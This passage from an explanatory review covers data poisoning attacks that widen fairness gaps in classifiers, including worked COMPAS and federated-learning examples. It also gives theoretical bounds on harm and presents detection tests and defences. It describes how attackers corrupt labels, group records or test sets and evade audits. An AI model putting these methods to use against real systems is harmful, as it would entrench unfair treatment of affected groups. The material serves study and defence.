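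The tolerance δ can explain most of the remaining difference between the results. The rerun's 0.143 for δ = 0.05 lies between the original Algorithm 1 results for δ = 0.1 and δ = 0.01. The two studies also used different classifiers, and an average of five runs is imprecise. For Algorithm 1 with δ = 0.01, the standard deviation between runs was 0.10, so the standard error of a five-run average is about 0.045.

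The rerun is therefore compatible with the original results for Algorithm 1 but provides no evidence about the headline figures of 0.37 and 0.53. Van and colleagues found that their attacks widened the gap more than the earlier ones did, but this holds only for the version they appear to have tested. The largest equalized odds difference in their main COMPAS results was 0.215.

### What the filtering removed

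Both studies removed the 40% of COMPAS defendants who were hardest to predict, which took a much larger share of the smallest cell, the positives in the smaller group, than of the others. Chang and colleagues' figures for group sizes and labels imply that the smaller group originally had about 820 positives. Only about 230 remained after filtering, a loss of 72%, compared with 39% in the larger group. The share of positives in the smaller group fell from 39% to 18%.

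(The paper calls the larger group white. With 3,175 members, it matches the number of African-American defendants in the common version of the dataset, so the two labels are probably the wrong way round. The smallest cell would then be white defendants with a new arrest.)

Filtering made the attack easier. Without it, the smaller group's positives would have made up 15.6% of the training data, and 211 poisoned records would have been 39% of that cell instead of 58%. Filtering also makes "poison" a less apt term for the sampling attack, because nearly all of the smaller group's positives in the attacker's pool were real people whom the filter had removed. Putting 211 of them back brings the cell to 15.6% of the training set, almost exactly its original share.

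The resulting training data are still distorted, because hard cases return to one cell and remain missing from the other three. But the test set contains no hard cases, so the classifier scores worse for learning from people who belong to the real population. A test on unfiltered data could give a quite different result, so the size of the effect in these studies is a poor guide to what would happen to a real court's classifier. The mechanism doesn't depend on filtering, because a few records can dominate an error rate in any dataset with one small cell.

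### Other models and later studies

A decision tree or large neural network can fit a handful of unusual records without changing its predictions for everyone else, which logistic regression and linear support vector machines can't easily do. If such a model memorized all the poisoned records, the groups' error rates on the training data would already be nearly equal, and the constraint would change the predictions for other people very little. The difference between the groups' error rates on clean data might then depend much less on the poison. The reductions method also works with decision trees and neural networks, but neither study tested them.

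No direct replication of the 2020 experiment seems to have appeared since 2025. The closest recent work is Ruiz Guinazu's thesis, which reaches a similar conclusion about constrained logistic regression but uses a different attack and has weak evidence. Chan and Tong tested only unconstrained classifiers, arguing that many systems in use have no fairness adjustment and that unadjusted models show the worst cases that fairness methods are meant to reduce. The COMPAS results cast doubt on the second argument, because enforcing equalized odds sometimes increased the harm.

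*Fairis* (2026) studies a related problem in collaborative learning, where several organisations train a shared model without pooling their data. One of three participants deliberately trained its model to be unfair, and the system gave less weight to participants whose models looked unfair. On German Credit, this weighting lowered the honest participants' equalized odds difference from 0.390 to 0.364, which is a small change given that the results are averaged over three runs. On Adult, the weighting gave the honest participants no advantage, because their own models were already so unfair that the attacker's did not stand out.

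## What has been proved about fair learning from corrupted data

The poisoning experiments tested only a few attacks on a few learning methods, so a better method might have avoided the damage. Theorists have studied what any method could guarantee. Their answers depend on what the attacker can change and what kind of classifier the developer may use.

### The malicious noise model

Much of this work uses the malicious noise model, which the computer scientist Leslie Valiant introduced in 1985. Each training record has a probability α of falling under an adversary's control, independently of the others. The adversary can replace those records with anything at all, and knows the learning method, the population and the rest of the data, but can't choose which records to control. (This α has nothing to do with the weight α in Van and colleagues' attacks.)

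Corrupted records replace clean ones, so α is a share of the whole training set, and a poisoning ratio of 0.1 corresponds to an α of about 0.09.

### How far a measured rate can move

Blum, Okoroafor and colleagues (2023), in *On the Vulnerability of Fairness Constrained Learning to Malicious Noise*, calculated how much an adversary can change a fixed classifier's apparent rates. Take a group with population share r, and suppose the classifier labels a share q of it positive. After the corruption, clean members of the group make up (1 − α)r of the data. Let a be the share of the data that consists of corrupted records placed in this group, and e the part of a that the classifier labels positive. The apparent rate is then [(1 − α)rq + e] / [(1 − α)r + a], and subtracting q gives

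change in rate = (e − aq) / [(1 − α)r + a].

Because e lies between 0 and a, the top of this fraction is never larger than a in size. The fraction a / [(1 − α)r + a] grows with a, which can't exceed α. The change is therefore at most

α / [(1 − α)r + α].

This limit is the share of the group's records that would be corrupted if the adversary put every corrupted record in that group. The same argument works for a cell, with r replaced by the cell's share of the data. The table applies it to the 1,000-person example with α = 0.01, or about ten corrupted records.

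| Rate | Share of the data it depends on | Largest possible change |
|---|---|---|
| Positive predictions, group A | 0.80 | 0.012 |
| Positive predictions, group B | 0.20 | 0.048 |
| TPR, group A | 0.40 | 0.025 |
| TPR, group B | 0.05 | 0.168 |
| FPR, group A | 0.40 | 0.025 |
| FPR, group B | 0.15 | 0.063 |

A rate can change by the maximum amount only if it starts at 0 or 1. Group B's TPR of 0.70 could fall to 0.58 or rise to 0.75. For the smallest cell in the COMPAS experiment, the maximum change is 0.58.

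### No method is safe on every population

Konstantinov and Lampert (2021), in *Fairness-Aware PAC Learning from Corrupted Data*, proved that some harm is unavoidable when fairness is measured by equal opportunity or demographic parity. For any α below one half, they constructed a small set of classifiers from which the developer must choose. Whatever method the developer uses, there is a population and an adversary for which, with probability at least one half, the chosen classifier is less accurate and less fair than another in the set. This holds for any sample size, so more data doesn't help.

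For equal opportunity, let c be the share of the data in the smaller of the two groups' positive cells. When α is small compared with c, the excess error is at least α/(1 − α) and the excess TPR gap is at least

α / [2(1 − α)c].

With α = 0.01 and c = 0.05, as in the example, the error is at least 1 percentage point higher than necessary and the TPR gap is at least 0.10 wider. If the cell held 0.5% of the data, the gap could reach its maximum of 1. For demographic parity, the excess gap is at least α / [2(1 − α)r(1 − r)], where r is the smaller group's share of the population. This lower bound is 0.03 when the smaller group makes up 20% of the population.

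Two more theorems describe harm that checking accuracy would miss. In their constructions, the chosen classifier is as accurate as any in the set, but its gap is wider than necessary. With the example's cell sizes, the excess TPR gap is at least 0.09.

The proof for demographic parity uses two populations that differ only in two rare kinds of people. In one population, the first kind are positive members of the minority and the second kind are negative members of the majority. In the other, the two kinds have each other's group and label. The adversary adds records of both kinds with the opposite group and label, in the same numbers as the real ones, so the corrupted data look identical for both populations. The developer must choose between two classifiers, each perfect for one population and wrong about both rare kinds in the other. Any method must therefore choose wrongly at least half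 the time in one of the populations.

This construction is very different from an ordinary lending problem. With α = 0.01 and a minority of 20%, even the perfect classifier has a demographic parity gap of 0.97, because almost everyone in the majority is positive and almost everyone in the minority is negative. Choosing the wrong classifier raises the gap to 1. The set of classifiers also has to exclude any that gives everyone the same label, since such a classifier would always satisfy both criteria.

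Konstantinov and Lampert also describe methods whose worst-case harm grows at the same rate as these lower limits, α for error and α/c for the TPR gap. The harm matches the limits only up to constant factors, which are large. One of their guarantees applies only when a single classifier is best on both accuracy and fairness. It bounds the excess TPR gap by 8α / (c/3 + α), plus an error that disappears with enough data. In the example this bound is 3, which is uninformative because no gap can exceed 1. The bound falls below 1 only if α is less than about c/21, which is 0.24% of the data in the example.

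They leave lower limits for other criteria as an open question, but the equalized odds difference is at least as large as any TPR gap that their construction forces.

### What random decisions can rescue

Blum and colleagues give the developer more freedom by letting the classifier ignore the features of some people in each group and assign their labels by tossing a biased coin. The final classifier must satisfy the fairness criterion exactly on the corrupted data, and they measure how much accuracy it loses on clean data. They assume unlimited data, separate treatment of each group, and at least one classifier in the original set that satisfies the criterion on clean data. Their guarantees cover only accuracy, so the final classifier may still violate the criterion on clean data.

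For demographic parity, the worst loss is of order α, meaning at most a constant times α. An adversary can greatly change the apparent rate of a small group, but correcting it affects few people. The number of changed labels in a group, as a share of the population, is at most r times the change in its rate:

r × α / [(1 − α)r + α] ≤ α / (1 − α).

With two groups, the developer needs to change at most 2α/(1 − α) of all labels, or about 2% when α is 0.01. Learning without a fairness constraint also has a worst-case loss of order α.

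For equal opportunity, the worst-case loss is of order √α. Suppose α is 0.01, group B is 10% of the population, both groups are half positive, and a perfect classifier is available. The adversary adds records to group B that look exactly like its real negatives but are labelled positive. These make up 17% of the group's apparent positives, so the perfect classifier seems to have a TPR of 0.83 in group B and 1 in group A. The developer can't tell the false records from the real negatives. To equalize the TPRs, the developer can either label everyone in group B positive, which mislabels 5% of the population, or lower group A's TPR to 0.83, which mislabels 7.6%. The loss is therefore at least 5%, five times α.

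This attack does the most damage when the group makes up about √α of the data. A larger group dilutes the false records, and if the group is smaller, the developer can label everyone in it positive without losing much accuracy.

Equalized odds closes off that second escape. Blum and colleagues consider a group B that makes up no more than α of the population, again with both groups half positive. The adversary copies every record in group B and gives the copy the opposite label. Positives and negatives in group B are now indistinguishable, so any classifier has the same apparent TPR and FPR there, say p. A coin toss can change p but can't separate the two rates. Group A must then also have a TPR and FPR of p, and its error rate is

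½(1 − p) + ½p = ½.

A classifier that could have been perfect misclassifies half of group A. Under equal opportunity, the developer could have labelled everyone in group B positive and kept the predictions for group A unchanged, losing at most α/2 in accuracy. Equalized odds rules this out because group B's false positive rate would be 1, and group A's would have to match it.

The loss is "constant" in the sense that reducing α doesn't reduce it, provided the population contains an equally small group. If group B is larger, the adversary can copy only some of its records. When a share s of the group's records are corrupted, a perfect classifier has an apparent TPR of 1 − s and an apparent FPR of s, and no classifier can have a larger difference between the two. Matching these rates on group A requires mislabelling at least a share s of it.

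The next table gives the smallest share of the population that a classifier must mislabel to satisfy each of the three criteria when α = 0.01 and the adversary puts all the corrupted records into group B. In this example, half of each group is positive and a perfect classifier is available.

| Group B's share | Demographic parity | Equal opportunity | Equalized odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.5% | 3.7% | 3.8% |
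| 10% | 0.4% | 5.0% | 8.3% |
| 5% | 0.4% | 2.5% | 16.0% |
| 1% | 0.2% | 0.5% | 49.5% |

With a group of 20%, equalized odds costs hardly more than equal opportunity. The difference between them appears only as the group shrinks.

The same copying attack also causes a constant loss under predictive parity, which requires equal precision across groups. Under calibration, the loss is only of order α if the developer can recalibrate each group's scores after the attack.

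### Bias that a constraint can repair

A fairness constraint can also make a classifier more accurate. Blum and Stangl (2019), in *Recovering from Biased Data*, study training data in which some of group B's positives are missing or mislabelled as negative. They assume that the best possible classifier labels the same share of each group positive and makes random errors at the same rate in both groups. The groups then have equal base rates, unlike those in the COMPAS data.

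Suppose the best classifier is wrong about a third of the time, and two thirds of group B's positives are missing from the data. Among the members of group B whom this classifier labels positive, there were originally two positives for every negative, but now there are two for every three negatives. A learner that only minimizes mistakes on these data will label everyone in group B negative.

Equal opportunity prevents this, because a TPR of zero in group B would require a TPR of zero in group A, where the data are sound. The best classifier is still allowed. The missing positives are a random sample, so removing them doesn't change its TPR. Let e be the best classifier's error rate, β the share of group B's positives that remain, and r group B's share of the population. If only positives are missing, the constrained learner finds the best classifier when

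(1 − r)(1 − 2e) + r[(1 − e)β − e] > 0.

With these numbers, the condition holds if group B makes up less than three quarters of the population. A more general theorem also covers mislabelled positives and missing negatives. If group B is at most a third of the population and e is below a quarter, equal opportunity corrects any combination of these biases that leaves some correctly labelled positives and some negatives in group B.

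Enforcing equalized odds corrects for missing positives under the same condition, but not for mislabelled ones. Suppose group B has 100 positives and 100 negatives, and 20 of the positives are mislabelled as negative. A perfect classifier labels those 20 people positive, so its apparent FPR is 20/120, or 0.17, in group B and zero in group A. It therefore violates equalized odds on the corrupted data, though it still satisfies equal opportunity.

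These results are consistent with the theorems about adversaries, which assume a different kind of corruption. Blum and Stangl assume that the bias affects group B's positives regardless of their features. An adversary places false records where the best classifier will get them wrong, which changes that classifier's apparent true positive rate (TPR) and can make it appear to violate the constraint.

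*How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (Sharma and Deshpande, 2023) proves that the general conditions for equal opportunity are necessary as well as sufficient in this model. It also extends the result to error rates that vary from person to person, and to arbitrary populations if the best classifier is both fair and robust. The bias still has to follow a simple pattern, such as dropping or relabelling a fixed share of a cell at random.

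### Changing only group membership or labels

*Fair Classification with Adversarial Perturbations* (Celis, Mehrotra and Vishnoi, 2021) considers an adversary that can change only the group recorded in a record, so the features and true labels stay correct. This adversary is stronger than the malicious one in one respect, because it can choose which records make up the share η that it changes.

They measure fairness by the ratio of the lowest group rate to the highest, and give a method with guarantees on both accuracy and fairness. With enough data, the resulting classifier's error is at most about 2η above that of the best fair classifier, and its ratio falls short of the required value by at most an amount of order η/λ. For TPR, each group's true positives under the best fair classifier must make up at least a fraction λ of the data. The method excludes classifiers with too few true positives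 in any group, since changing a few records could greatly alter their ratios.

The developer has to know η and λ. If the best fair classifier found 35 of group B's 50 positives in the example, λ would be 0.035. With one changed record in a thousand and a required ratio of 1, the guarantee allows a shortfall of about 0.24. With ten, it allows more than 1, so it guarantees nothing. But Celis and colleagues prove that without some lower limit, no method can guarantee both useful accuracy and useful fairness for demographic parity, however small η is.

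*Preserving AUC Fairness in Learning with Noisy Protected Groups* (2025) applies a similar idea to AUC fairness, which compares how well a model's scores rank positives above negatives within and between groups. The paper proves that if a classifier meets this criterion on wrongly recorded groups, it violates the criterion on the true groups by at most an amount that depends on how much the two sets of data differ. The theorem doesn't cover TPR and FPR at a particular threshold.

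Jo and colleagues calculate how few records their attack on equal opportunity has to change before an unfair classifier looks perfectly fair. The adversary can choose any records, and the smallest share is

(distance × smaller cell) / max(TPR, 1 − TPR),

where the TPR is the overall one, the distance is the largest difference between a group's TPR and the overall TPR, and the smaller cell is the smaller of the two groups' shares of positives in the data. In the example this is 0.089 × 0.05 / 0.789 = 0.0056, or about six records in 1,000. The adversary moves six of the positives that the classifier missed from group B to group A, and both groups then have a TPR of about 0.79.

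If the unfair classifier is the single most accurate one when fairness is ignored, this is also the fewest changes that would make a learner under an equal opportunity constraint choose it, and the constraint then has no effect. Hiding the example's FPR gap as well would take about 13 more changes, by the same calculation applied to negatives. An adversary could therefore make the classifier appear to satisfy equalized odds by changing about 2% of the records.

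### Worst cases and typical data

A lower limit of this kind proves that at least one bad population exists. It doesn't show how common such populations are or whether COMPAS or a bank's loan records resemble one. The adversary in the proof also has unlimited computing power and knows the whole population. Konstantinov and Lampert describe their strong adversary and style of analysis as mostly of theoretical interest. Attackers with much less power did serious damage in the COMPAS experiment, but only after the researchers had filtered out most of the smallest cell.

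The formulas are a better guide to which datasets are at risk. Nearly all of them compare the amount of corruption with the size of a group or cell, so corrupting 1% of the data is minor for a cell that holds 40% of it but severe for one that holds 1%.

The results for equalized odds also assume exactly equal rates, while developers usually allow a tolerance δ. In the copying attack, this tolerance allows group A to have a TPR higher by δ and an FPR lower by δ, which reduces its error rate by δ. If α = 0.01 and group B makes up 20% of the data, a tolerance of 0.05 removes the loss completely. If group B makes up only 1%, the classifier would still misclassify about 45% of group A.

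## Using the measure to detect poisoning damage

The theorems show how much harm a known amount of corruption can do. A developer usually has to reason in the other direction, from a change in error rates to a possible cause. Suppose a bank retrains its loan classifier on new records, and the equalized odds difference on its test set rises from 0.10 to 0.22. The bank needs to know whether the groups' error rates have really moved apart, whether the new training data caused the change, and whether somebody corrupted the data on purpose. The equalized odds difference helps answer only the first question. The bank has to retrain the classifier on different versions of the data to find the cause, and it needs evidence about people to show intent.

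Poisoning is by definition intentional, as *Provably effective detection of effective data poisoning attacks* (2025) makes explicit. A careless clerk and an attacker who mislabel the same 20 applications produce identical training sets, so no calculation on the classifier's predictions can distinguish the two cases.

### A before-and-after test

*Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* (2026) trained image classifiers on clean data, retrained them separately for each kind and amount of poisoning, and tested them all on the same unmodified images. It used one fixed random seed, so its results can't show how much retraining alone would have changed a classifier.

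A developer can use the same design with repeated training added. Nobody can be sure that the old data were clean, so the baseline is usually the last classifier that passed an audit. The test then has six steps:

1. Set aside a test set before the new data arrive. It needs true labels and group membership for everyone, and the people who supply training data must have no way to change it.
2. Run the old and new classifiers on the same people. Record the TPR and FPR of each group, as well as accuracy and the equalized odds difference. The four rates show which group's results changed, and in which direction.
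3. Retrain several times on the old data with different seeds and different resamples of the records, to learn how much the rates normally vary.
4. Fix the threshold for an alarm before looking at the new results.
5. In each cell, count the people whose prediction changed from right to wrong and from wrong to right, and test whether the imbalance could be chance.
6. If there is an alarm, look for drift in the population, changed data sources and suspect records.

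One simple threshold is the largest equalized odds difference among 19 classifiers retrained on the old data. If the new data are no different from the old, a classifier trained on the new data is equally likely to take any place in a ranking of all 20, so it will exceed the threshold only 5% of the time. The upward bias of the measure does not distort this comparison, because it affects all 20 classifiers in the same way.

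### Six changes among 50 positives

In the 1,000-person example, the old classifier finds 35 of group B's 50 positives. McNemar's test compares two classifiers on the same people and uses only the people whose prediction changed. If the classifiers have the same TPR in the population, each changed prediction is equally likely to have gone from right to wrong or from wrong to right.

If all n changes are from right to wrong, the probability of a result at least this one-sided, in either direction, is 2 × (1/2)ⁿ. This is 0.063 for five changes and 0.031 for six, so six is the smallest number that reaches the 5% level. With six such changes, the classifier would find 29 of the 50 positives, and the TPR would fall by 0.12, from 0.70 to 0.58.

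Changes in the other direction raise the number needed:

| Wrong to right | Right to wrong, at least | Fall in TPR |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6 | 0.12 |
| 1 | 8 | 0.14 |
| 2 | 10 | 0.16 |
| 5 | 15 | 0.20 |

Testing the classifiers on the same people makes considerably smaller falls in the true positive rate detectable. If each classifier were tested on a separate set of 50 positives, the rate would have to fall by about 0.20, from 0.70 to 0.50, before a standard two-proportion test detected the change.

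If an auditor tests all four cells, the Bonferroni correction raises the minimum from six one-way changes to eight, a fall of 0.16.

The test also misses many real changes. Suppose poisoning gives each of the 35 positives that the old classifier found a 6-in-35 chance of being missed, and leaves the other 15 unchanged. The expected fall in the true positive rate is 0.12, but 43% of the time fewer than six predictions will change and the test will detect nothing, even without the correction for four cells.

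McNemar's test covers one group's rate, while the TPR gap also depends on group A. If b people in a cell of m change from right to wrong and c change from wrong to right, the variance of the change in the rate is approximately

[b + c − (b − c)²/m] / m².

Suppose group B has six changes from right to wrong, and group A's 400 positives have ten changes in each direction. Group A's TPR stays the same and the gap widens by 0.12, with a standard error of 0.047 and a 95% interval of about 0.03 to 0.21. This interval is rough because it is based on so few changes.

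A significant result shows that these two classifiers have different rates, but the new data may not be the cause, because retraining on the old data might also have changed six predictions. The repeated training in step 3 is meant to distinguish between these explanations.

### Looking for the cause in the training data

Drift is a change in the population, for instance when a recession alters who repays. It can affect the new classifier through the training data, and the classifier may then do worse on an old test set but better on current applicants. Testing both classifiers on a recent, independently labelled sample would show whether this has happened. Drift can't explain the result by making the test harder, since both classifiers are tested on the same people.

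The bank can check its data sources by leaving out one at a time and retraining. If the new records come from five branches and group B's TPR returns to 0.70 only when one particular branch is left out, that branch's records probably caused the fall. Each version needs several training runs, because ordinary variation between runs could otherwise make the wrong branch look responsible. The method can also miss a cause that two branches share, because removing either one leaves the other's records in place.

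*Associative Poisoning to Generative Machine Learning* (2025) lists several methods for dealing with individual suspect records, which are rejecting records that lower accuracy, flagging outliers, and using a small trusted dataset to guide training. Rejecting records that lower accuracy works poorly against fairness attacks, which can widen the gap considerably with little loss of accuracy. Outlier checks can miss false labels on records that otherwise look ordinary. A trusted dataset is more useful if it includes group membership, because the bank can then check how each batch of records affects each group's error rates.

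*IFFair* (2025) uses influence functions, which estimate, without retraining, how a model would change if one training record were removed. The method adds up each record's estimated effect on the model's loss across everyone in a group, then reweights the training records to reduce the bias. These estimates can trace a gap to particular records but can't identify who supplied them. An accurate record of an unusual person can have as much influence as a false one, especially in a small cell.

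Other methods trace a gap to features. *Shapley meets Rawls* (2026) divides a gap between groups, including a gap in equalized odds, into contributions from each feature, and provides a statistical test that takes less time than the bootstrap. If postcode suddenly accounted for most of a gap, an investigator would know to check the postcodes in the new records. *Explanation-Aware Fairness Beyond Output Parity* (2026) warns that a small gap in a model's outputs can hide larger differences between features, because positive and negative contributions cancel.

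Researchers in poisoning forensics try to trace an attack back to its source. According to *Beware What You Autocomplete* (2026), methods for models that many parties train together usually start from a misclassified target and need records of the updates made during training. None of these methods identifies an attacker from a change in group error rates. A wider gap in error rates does not give an investigator a misclassified target to start from, because any of the extra errors could be an ordinary mistake.

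### Damage that the test misses

**Contaminated test data.** Suppose again that poisoning makes the classifier miss 15 more of group B's positives, but that the attacker also relabels those 15 people as negative in the test set. The old and new classifiers then both appear to find 20 of 35 positives, because the 15 people on whom they disagree no longer count as positives. Both have a TPR of 0.57 and an equalized odds difference of 0.23. Group B's FPR even appears to fall, from 0.18 to 0.09.

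TPR and FPR can't be calculated without true labels, which may arrive late or never. A loan can take months to default, and the bank never learns whether the applicants it refused would have repaid. *Model Monitoring in the Absence of Labeled Data via Feature Attributions Distributions* (2025) describes a check that needs no new labels. A second classifier is trained to predict people's group from how much each feature contributed to the model's predictions. If it succeeds, that is a sign of unequal treatment, which can serve as an early warning.

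A bank that checks equalized odds only between women and men could miss an attack on older applicants. Pooling subgroups can also hide damage. If group B's positives consist of two subgroups of 25, and the classifier finds five more people in one and five fewer in the other, the group's TPR remains 0.70. The signed average odds difference also hides damage when opposite gaps in TPR and FPR cancel.

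In a small cell, even a large change in the rate may not be statistically significant. If the old classifier gets all five people in a cell right and the new one gets all five wrong, the rate changes by 1, the maximum possible. The exact test gives a p-value of 0.063 for this change, so no result from this cell alone can be significant at the 5% level.

An attack that harms every group equally does not increase the equalized odds difference. Some of Van and colleagues' attacks greatly reduced accuracy while the difference stayed the same or fell. *GuardFed* (Li, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) reports more extreme results from models that many parties trained together on COMPAS. An attack on one model cut accuracy from 65.6% to 52.3% and the TPR gap from 0.118 to 0.056. Another model ended up with 50% accuracy and a gap of zero. Li and colleagues therefore treat a gap on COMPAS as valid only if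 accuracy is above 60%. This rules out useless models, but a model that loses several points of accuracy in every group can still pass.

A backdoor in an image classifier, like one in a text classifier, shows up only if the test set contains its trigger. *Empirical Evaluation of Data Poisoning Attacks in Supervised Learning* needed a second test set, with a small white square stamped on its images, to measure the damage. A defender who doesn't know the trigger can't build such a test set.

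### Ordinary causes mistaken for an attack

Frequent testing produces false alarms. A bank that retrains every month and tests four cells each time runs 48 tests a year. At the 5% significance level, it could expect up to 2.4 false alarms.

Most alarms will be false if attacks are rare. Suppose the test raises an alarm for 57% of attacks and 5% of clean retrainings, and attackers corrupt one retraining in 100. In 10,000 retrainings, attacks would trigger 57 alarms and clean retrainings would trigger 495, so only about one alarm in ten would be correct.

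Repeating the test and retraining without the suspect records can show that the data caused the change, but the cause may still be innocent. A new branch might define default differently, or a hospital might change how it codes a diagnosis. The mammogram study showed that accidental mislabelling can lower one group's TPR in the same way as a deliberate attack. False labels concentrated in one cell do not prove intent either, because a careless clerk who handles most of one community's applications would produce the same pattern.

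Evidence of intent has to come from outside the measure. A developer can check access logs to see who changed a record and when, and the original documents to see whether its label was ever correct. Without such evidence, the developer can justify removing the records or no longer using the source, but not accusing anyone of an attack.

Roh, Lee and colleagues (2020) argue in *FR-Train* that fairness methods mistake poisoning for ordinary bias and sacrifice accuracy to correct an imbalance that the attacker created.

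### Training that resists poison and bias together

FR-Train was an early attempt to deal with both problems. It trains a classifier against two other models, called discriminators. One is trained to predict a person's group from the classifier's prediction, and the other to distinguish training records with predicted labels from clean records with true labels. The classifier learns to make both tasks harder. FR-Train also gives more weight to records that the second discriminator rates as clean.

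Roh and colleagues' main results use the ratio of the groups' positive prediction rates, where 1 means demographic parity. This ratio doesn't measure equalized odds, for which they give results in a supplement. They flipped the labels of 10% of the COMPAS training data, all in one group. The accuracy of a standard fairness method fell from 68.0% to 57.0%, while FR-Train's accuracy fell only from 67.6% to 67.0% and its ratio stayed near 0.84. Over ten random seeds, however, FR-Train averaged 65.3% accuracy and a ratio of 0.83, so the main result was better than a typical run.

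FR-Train needs a set of clean data. For COMPAS, Roh and colleagues paid crowd workers to label a set 5% as large as the training data, and the results were almost the same as true labels would have given. In a test on synthetic data, a clean set 0.1% as large as the training data made training worse.

In *Sample Selection for Fair and Robust Training*, Roh, Whang and colleagues (2021) tried to avoid relying on clean data. A common way to remove suspect records is to delete those with the highest loss. On COMPAS, with sex as the sensitive attribute, the smallest cell also had the highest loss throughout training, so this method deleted its records most often. With 10% of labels flipped to reduce accuracy, deletion alone raised accuracy from 50.3% to 53.6% but raised the equalized odds measure from 0.123 to 0.145.

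The method still favors records with low loss but limits each cell's share of the selected records. During training, it raises the limit for cells that the model predicts badly and gives extra weight to records from any cell that falls short. The table shows results on COMPAS when the attacker flips labels in one group.

| Training method | Equalized odds measure | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary logistic regression | 0.668 | 51.3% |
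| Sample selection | 0.084 | 54.5% |
| FR-Train, with clean data | 0.081 | 61.1% |

This measure is the largest distance between a group's TPR or FPR and the overall rate. With two groups, a value of 0.084 means that the larger of the TPR and FPR gaps between them is between 0.084 and 0.168. The accuracies are also very low. A classifier that is right 54.5% of the time is only slightly better than a coin toss, and a coin toss satisfies equalized odds. Sample selection clearly prevented the extreme gap, but the resulting classifier is hardly usable. Roh and colleagues prove that choosing the best set of records exactly is computationally hard. Their evidence that the method makes classifiers fairer is experimental.

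### Attacks on federated learning

In federated learning, participants called clients each train a model on their own data and send the changes to a central server. The server averages these updates and sends back the new shared model, and the process repeats. Because the server never sees the clients' data, it can't check the labels. *Attacks on fairness in Federated Learning* (2023) introduced attacks on fairness in this setting and discussed how existing defences against backdoors might be adapted to stop them.

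*EAB-FL* (Meerza and Liu, 2024) describes a model poisoning attack, which changes updates rather than data. A malicious client first trains normally, then trains further on records from the favoured group, selected because they would make the model worse for the targeted group. This extra training mostly changes parts of the network that contribute little to predictions for the favoured group, and keeps the update close to an honest client's.

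One study of an attack by malicious clients reports the TPR gap and the demographic parity gap. On celebrity photographs, the attack raised the TPR gap between women and men from 0.23 to 0.41 and lowered accuracy from 91% to 88%. On the Adult dataset, the TPR gap by race rose from 0.25 to 0.41 and accuracy fell from 83% to 80%. It is unclear how many malicious clients the attack needs, because the main table gives the chance that a client is malicious as 0.1 for the photographs, but according to the text, the gap reaches 0.41 as this chance rises to 0.3.

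In *Fairness-Constrained Optimization Attack in Federated Learning*, Kasyap, Fang and colleagues (2025) describe an attack in which a malicious client minimizes its ordinary loss minus a multiple of a fairness measure, so greater unfairness lowers the total. They normally used demographic parity for the attack but also report equalized odds. They don't specify how their definition of equalized odds combines the gaps in TPR and FPR.

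The table gives the equalized odds results for ten clients, with accuracy in brackets. FairFed gives less weight to clients whose fairness differs from the overall level. FairTrade is designed to balance fairness and accuracy, and Krum keeps the update most similar to the others.

| Data and server rule | No attack | One malicious client | Two malicious clients |
|---|---|---|---|
| Adult, plain averaging | 0.298 (70.8%) | 0.369 (72.4%) | 0.430 (71.3%) |
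| Adult, FairFed | 0.296 (70.8%) | 0.370 (72.3%) | 0.428 (71.4%) |
| Adult, FairTrade | 0.088 (70.8%) | 0.091 (70.0%) | 0.096 (69.7%) |
| Adult divided by attribute, plain averaging | 0.224 (72.3%) | 0.577 (59.6%) | 0.997 (50.3%) |
| Law school records, Krum | 0.065 (85.1%) | 0.061 (84.0%) | 0.037 (79.4%) |
| KDD, FairFed | 0.358 (91.2%) | 0.304 (88.6%) | 0.361 (89.1%) |

When Adult was randomly divided among the clients, one malicious client raised the measure by 0.07 under plain averaging, while accuracy increased slightly, so checking only accuracy would not have revealed the attack. When the data was divided by attribute, the attack did much more damage, but the loss of accuracy would have exposed it. In the last two rows, equalized odds improved with one malicious client, so a falling value doesn't mean that every participant is honest.

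The headline claim that the attack increases bias by up to 90% needs careful reading because the absolute increase is less than one percentage point. The demographic parity gap rose from 0.001 to 0.010 on KDD under FairTrade. Kasyap and colleagues divide the increase by the new value to get 90%, whereas the usual method of dividing by the original value gives 900%.

They also ran EAB-FL on Adult with one malicious client and found almost no effect under plain averaging (0.297, compared with 0.298 without an attack). This doesn't refute the earlier result, since Meerza and Liu used a different measure and a larger share of malicious clients on Adult, but it suggests that the size of the effect depends heavily on the set-up.

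### Defences that score each client

GuardFed has the server test each client's model itself. The server holds clean records equal to 1% of the training data and generates enough synthetic records to bring the total to 5%. It measures the model's TPR gap on these data and compares the client's update with that of a reference model trained to be fair. The client's trust score is

similarity to the reference update × e^(−τ × TPR gap),

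where τ determines how severely the server punishes unfairness. The server ignores clients whose score is below a threshold.

In one COMPAS test, 20% of the selected clients swapped the recorded groups in their data. With similar data at every client, the TPR gap rose from 0.118 to 0.193 under plain averaging but fell from 0.044 to 0.004 under GuardFed, with accuracy around 65% throughout. Li and colleagues define their measure as the TPR gap but later call it the equalized odds difference. Because the measure omits the FPR gap, an attack that widened only that gap would not affect the fairness part of the score. Their support for the defence is experimental, and the defence depends on the server's clean data.

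*Fairis*, from August 2026, uses a simpler rule. Each client reports its TPR gap F on its own data, and the server weights that client's update in proportion to η − F, where η is a constant slightly above 1. With η = 1.01 and three clients whose gaps are 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20, the values of η − F are 0.41, 0.81 and 0.81, so the most biased client gets 20% of the weight instead of the third it would get under equal weighting.

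The paper proves that a client's weight falls as its own gap rises if the other clients' gaps stay the same, and that no client's weight reaches zero. If the server also limits the size of each update, this restricts how far a biased client can move the shared model in a round. The Lean proof assistant has checked the results. They don't guarantee fair results for the honest clients' customers, and they assume that every client reports its gap truthfully. Confirming who sent a gap doesn't establish that it is correct, because the sender may have calculated it falsely.

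The rule gives a client more than an equal share of the weight exactly when its gap is below the average. On Taiwanese credit data, it cut an attacker's weight from 0.333 to 0.198, although the attack lowered the accuracy of the attacker's model by less than one percentage point. On Adult, where the attacker did not stand out, a mild attacker received 0.343, slightly more than an equal share. The paper did not test FairTrade, which contained the attack by Kasyap and colleagues much better than FairFed did, and describes this comparison as the most important missing experiment.

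A client can exploit FairFed by steering its own gap towards the announced average. In a test on German Credit, this raised the attacker's weight only from 0.342 to 0.349, and its model kept 21% of the gap it could otherwise have created. The honest clients reported gaps of zero, so the attacker could match them only by making its model nearly fair.

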